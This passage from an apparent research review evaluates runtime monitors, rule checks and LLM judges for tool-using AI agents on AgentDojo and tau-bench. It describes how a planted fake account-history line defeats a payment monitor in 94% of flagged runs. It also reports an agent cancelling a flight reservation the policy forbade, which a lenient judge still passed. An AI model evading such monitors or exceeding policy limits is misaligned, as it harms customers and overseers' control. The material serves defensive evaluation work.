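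Early detection was less common than the overall detection rate suggests. An alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and only at that call in another 17.7%. An alarm at the final call is early enough to stop it if the monitor can hold the call, but too late if the monitor only reads a log.

### What the recordings leave out

The false alarms arise mainly because the recorded runs contain no user approvals, and have little to do with the rule language. In each of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the user sends a single message and so cannot approve anything the agent proposes later. A rule such as "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore raises an alarm at every payment, as would a list of risky words. In the banking tasks, where legitimate payments are common, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless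 runs.

τ-bench provides a useful contrast because its simulated customers answer the agent's proposals. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, a customer gave permission before the agent changed any data. The corresponding share in STAC was 0.6%. However, τ-bench has no attack labels, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

More detailed rules performed better when the recordings contained the necessary data. One rule raises an alarm only if the agent pays someone who has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with a rule that raises an alarm at every payment, it reduced the share of harmless banking runs with alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but the reduction in false alarms was also clear in 700 harmless banking runs from many models.

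An attacker can often defeat this rule by writing text that looks like account data. One planted line naming the attacker as an earlier recipient removed the alarm in 94.0% of the runs that the rule had flagged. A stricter version trusts a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent made. No planted line removed its alarms, and its detection and false-alarm rates were unchanged. The two versions give the same results on ordinary recordings, so a test without an attacker could not have shown which one to use.

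These recordings have no timestamps, so they could not be used to test rules about approvals that expire. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests such rules on specially written logs, and proposes that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the source of the data and an approval number. The shop could record all of these fairly easily, but an approval number is useful only if the workflow includes a step where somebody can approve.

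### Who decides whether a task succeeded

Safe success rates also depend on how researchers score the runs. A benchmark can compare the final database with a known correct one. A company with real customers usually has no correct database for comparison, so it may use a language model to judge the result from the conversation.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared these methods on 2,160 runs from tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's scoring and the model judge agreed on only 56.2% of the runs. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a run twice, but it was lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

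To establish which verdicts were right, two people labelled 120 runs and then settled their disagreements. Im also tested a simple check that compares whether the task called for any change to the database with whether the agent made one. In the table, a "forbidden write" is a change the agent made when it should have made none. The judges here had the complete conversation. Agreement figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

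| Method | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden writes caught, of 11 | All wrong decisions about writes caught, of 53 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 11 | 40 | 9 |
| Simple check | 76.6% | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 60.4% | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 61.5% | 0 | 7 | 0 |
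| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 73.7% | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 11 | 51 | 40 |

A judge can miss a serious mistake when the conversation is polite. In one run, the agent cancelled a flight reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended smoothly and the judge passed the run. Giving the judge the policy barely changed the weaker model's verdicts and made the stronger model reject most of the correct runs.

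The simple check's perfect score on forbidden writes is less impressive than it looks, because the definition of a forbidden write meant the check could hardly miss one. A run counted as a forbidden write if people rejected the decision and the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and the check flags all such changes. Someone must also specify in advance which requests call for a change. Most of the check's misses were required changes with the wrong content or timing. For example, a 400-dollar refund after an approval for 40 dollars would pass because the task called for a refund.

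The benchmark's own scoring would catch the wrong amount, but it can miss a violation that leaves the final result correct. For example, if the shop's agent paid the right amount without approval, the database might still look correct. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of the data-changing calls in the airline tasks, even where the final database was correct.

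None of the automatic methods judged the agent's compliance with the policy well. Labelling every run "compliant" would have matched the people's labels 68.8% of the time, and no method did better. The people also found compliance hard to judge. Even after they had clarified their criteria, their agreement had a kappa of 0.306, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is a problem for the safe success rate, because *v*ᵢ depends on that judgement. The definition of a safe run also varies between experiments. The people in Im's experiment accepted a run if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake on the way. Sah and colleagues counted any violation during the run, so the same run could be safe in one experiment and unsafe in the other.

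### A checker that received too little

Im also tested checks before each write. In the strictest version, a language model reviewed the proposed change, the agent could revise it twice, and the software ended the run if the reviewer still objected. Without any check, forbidden writes occurred in 11.1% of runs. The checks did not significantly reduce the rate of forbidden writes in either domain with either agent model.

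Two recorded runs suggest that one reason was the shortened conversation the reviewer received, which kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. That information was in the tool's result, but at character 950. In the other run, the shortened conversation omitted the step in which the customer had confirmed their identity.

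Im did not correct the fault and repeat the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the result the fault explains. The experiment also has other considerable limits. Im and a colleague labelled the runs, and only 11 labelled runs contained a forbidden write. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both from 2025.

### How strong the evidence is

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues uses GRADE, a method from medicine with four levels of certainty, to rate the evidence behind nine main claims in its 38 studies. Seven claims receive the lowest rating, "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Two receive "moderate" and none "high".

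The "moderate" claims are that no agent scored above 60% on one large safety benchmark, and that language models usually produce temporal-logic formulas with correct syntax. The claims with the lowest rating include those about AgentSpec and Agent-C, ProbGuard's early warnings, and *Agentproof*'s fast detection of defects. Most of these rest on one study in a narrow setting. A low rating is a good reason not to expect the same percentages from another agent, but it doesn't mean the claim is false. The proof behind a graph search, for example, is just as strong when few people have tested the program.

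Another of the seven claims is that enforcement reduces the safe success rate. The only evidence for this is *The Verifier Tax*, but its results show no such reduction. The review also suggests that agents invent identifiers to get around blocked actions, but the "John Doe" search happened in the set-up without a verifier, so a block cannot have caused it.

According to the review, the time added by five of six enforcement systems was not quantified, and none of the 38 studies measured the effect on the duration of a whole task. The studies do lack a common measure, since some report milliseconds per rule and others tokens per run. But the review overstates the lack of measurements, because Kamath and colleagues, whose paper is among the 38, timed whole tasks with and without AgentSpec.

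A single reviewer selected the studies in May 2026. In September, three of the review's authors independently screened 37 records from a repeated search, using only titles and abstracts. They agreed closely (kappa 0.81), but they found 11 relevant records that the review had left out, including *AgentGuard* and *Watchdogs and Oracles*, and judged three of the included studies to be out of scope. Nobody repeated the full-text selection or the extraction of results. The ratings are therefore a reasonable warning that the evidence is thin, but they don't cover the whole field.

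### The comparison that would test the combination

None of the experiments described so far compared the same agents under a graph check alone, a runtime monitor alone, and both together. Xavier and colleagues tested *Agentproof*'s graph check and its live monitor on different cases, and attacks on VeriGuard had stopped succeeding before Miculicich and colleagues added the proof. Neither experiment can therefore show how much combining two methods improves on the better one alone.

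A suitable experiment would need four conditions: no check, the graph check, the monitor, and both. For the refund agent, the likely results are easy to work out:

| Checks | A small claim when the graph has the extra edge | The model writes 400 dollars after an approval for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent pays without approval | The agent pays 400 dollars |
| Graph check | The developer removes the edge, and an employee reviews the claim | The agent pays 400 dollars |
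| Monitor | The monitor blocks the refund, and the customer gets nothing | The monitor blocks the call, and the agent may correct it |
| Both | The developer removes the edge, and an employee reviews the claim | The monitor blocks the call, and the agent may correct it |

Adding the graph check to the monitor would therefore raise the safe success rate without reducing the number of violations. An experiment that measured only violations would show no benefit from the graph check.

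The graph check helps only if somebody acts on its report, so the experiment has to include repairing the workflows. Researchers could give the same faulty workflows to several developers, provide the graph check to a randomly chosen subset of those developers, and then run every repaired workflow with and without the monitor. The faults should come from real projects rather than be invented by the researchers.

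The runs also need labels that are independent of the specification used by the checks. Otherwise, a monitor that perfectly enforces a wrong rule would get a perfect score. People could label a sample of runs, including some that every automatic method had passed. The researchers would have to decide beforehand whether a corrected mistake counts as a violation.

Such an experiment would need about 1,500 independent runs in each condition to detect a rise in the safe success rate from 60% to 65%, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Runs of the same workflow tend to fail in similar ways, so the actual number would be higher, and adding more workflows would help more than repeating the same few. Adding an alignment judge as a third check would double the number of conditions to eight.
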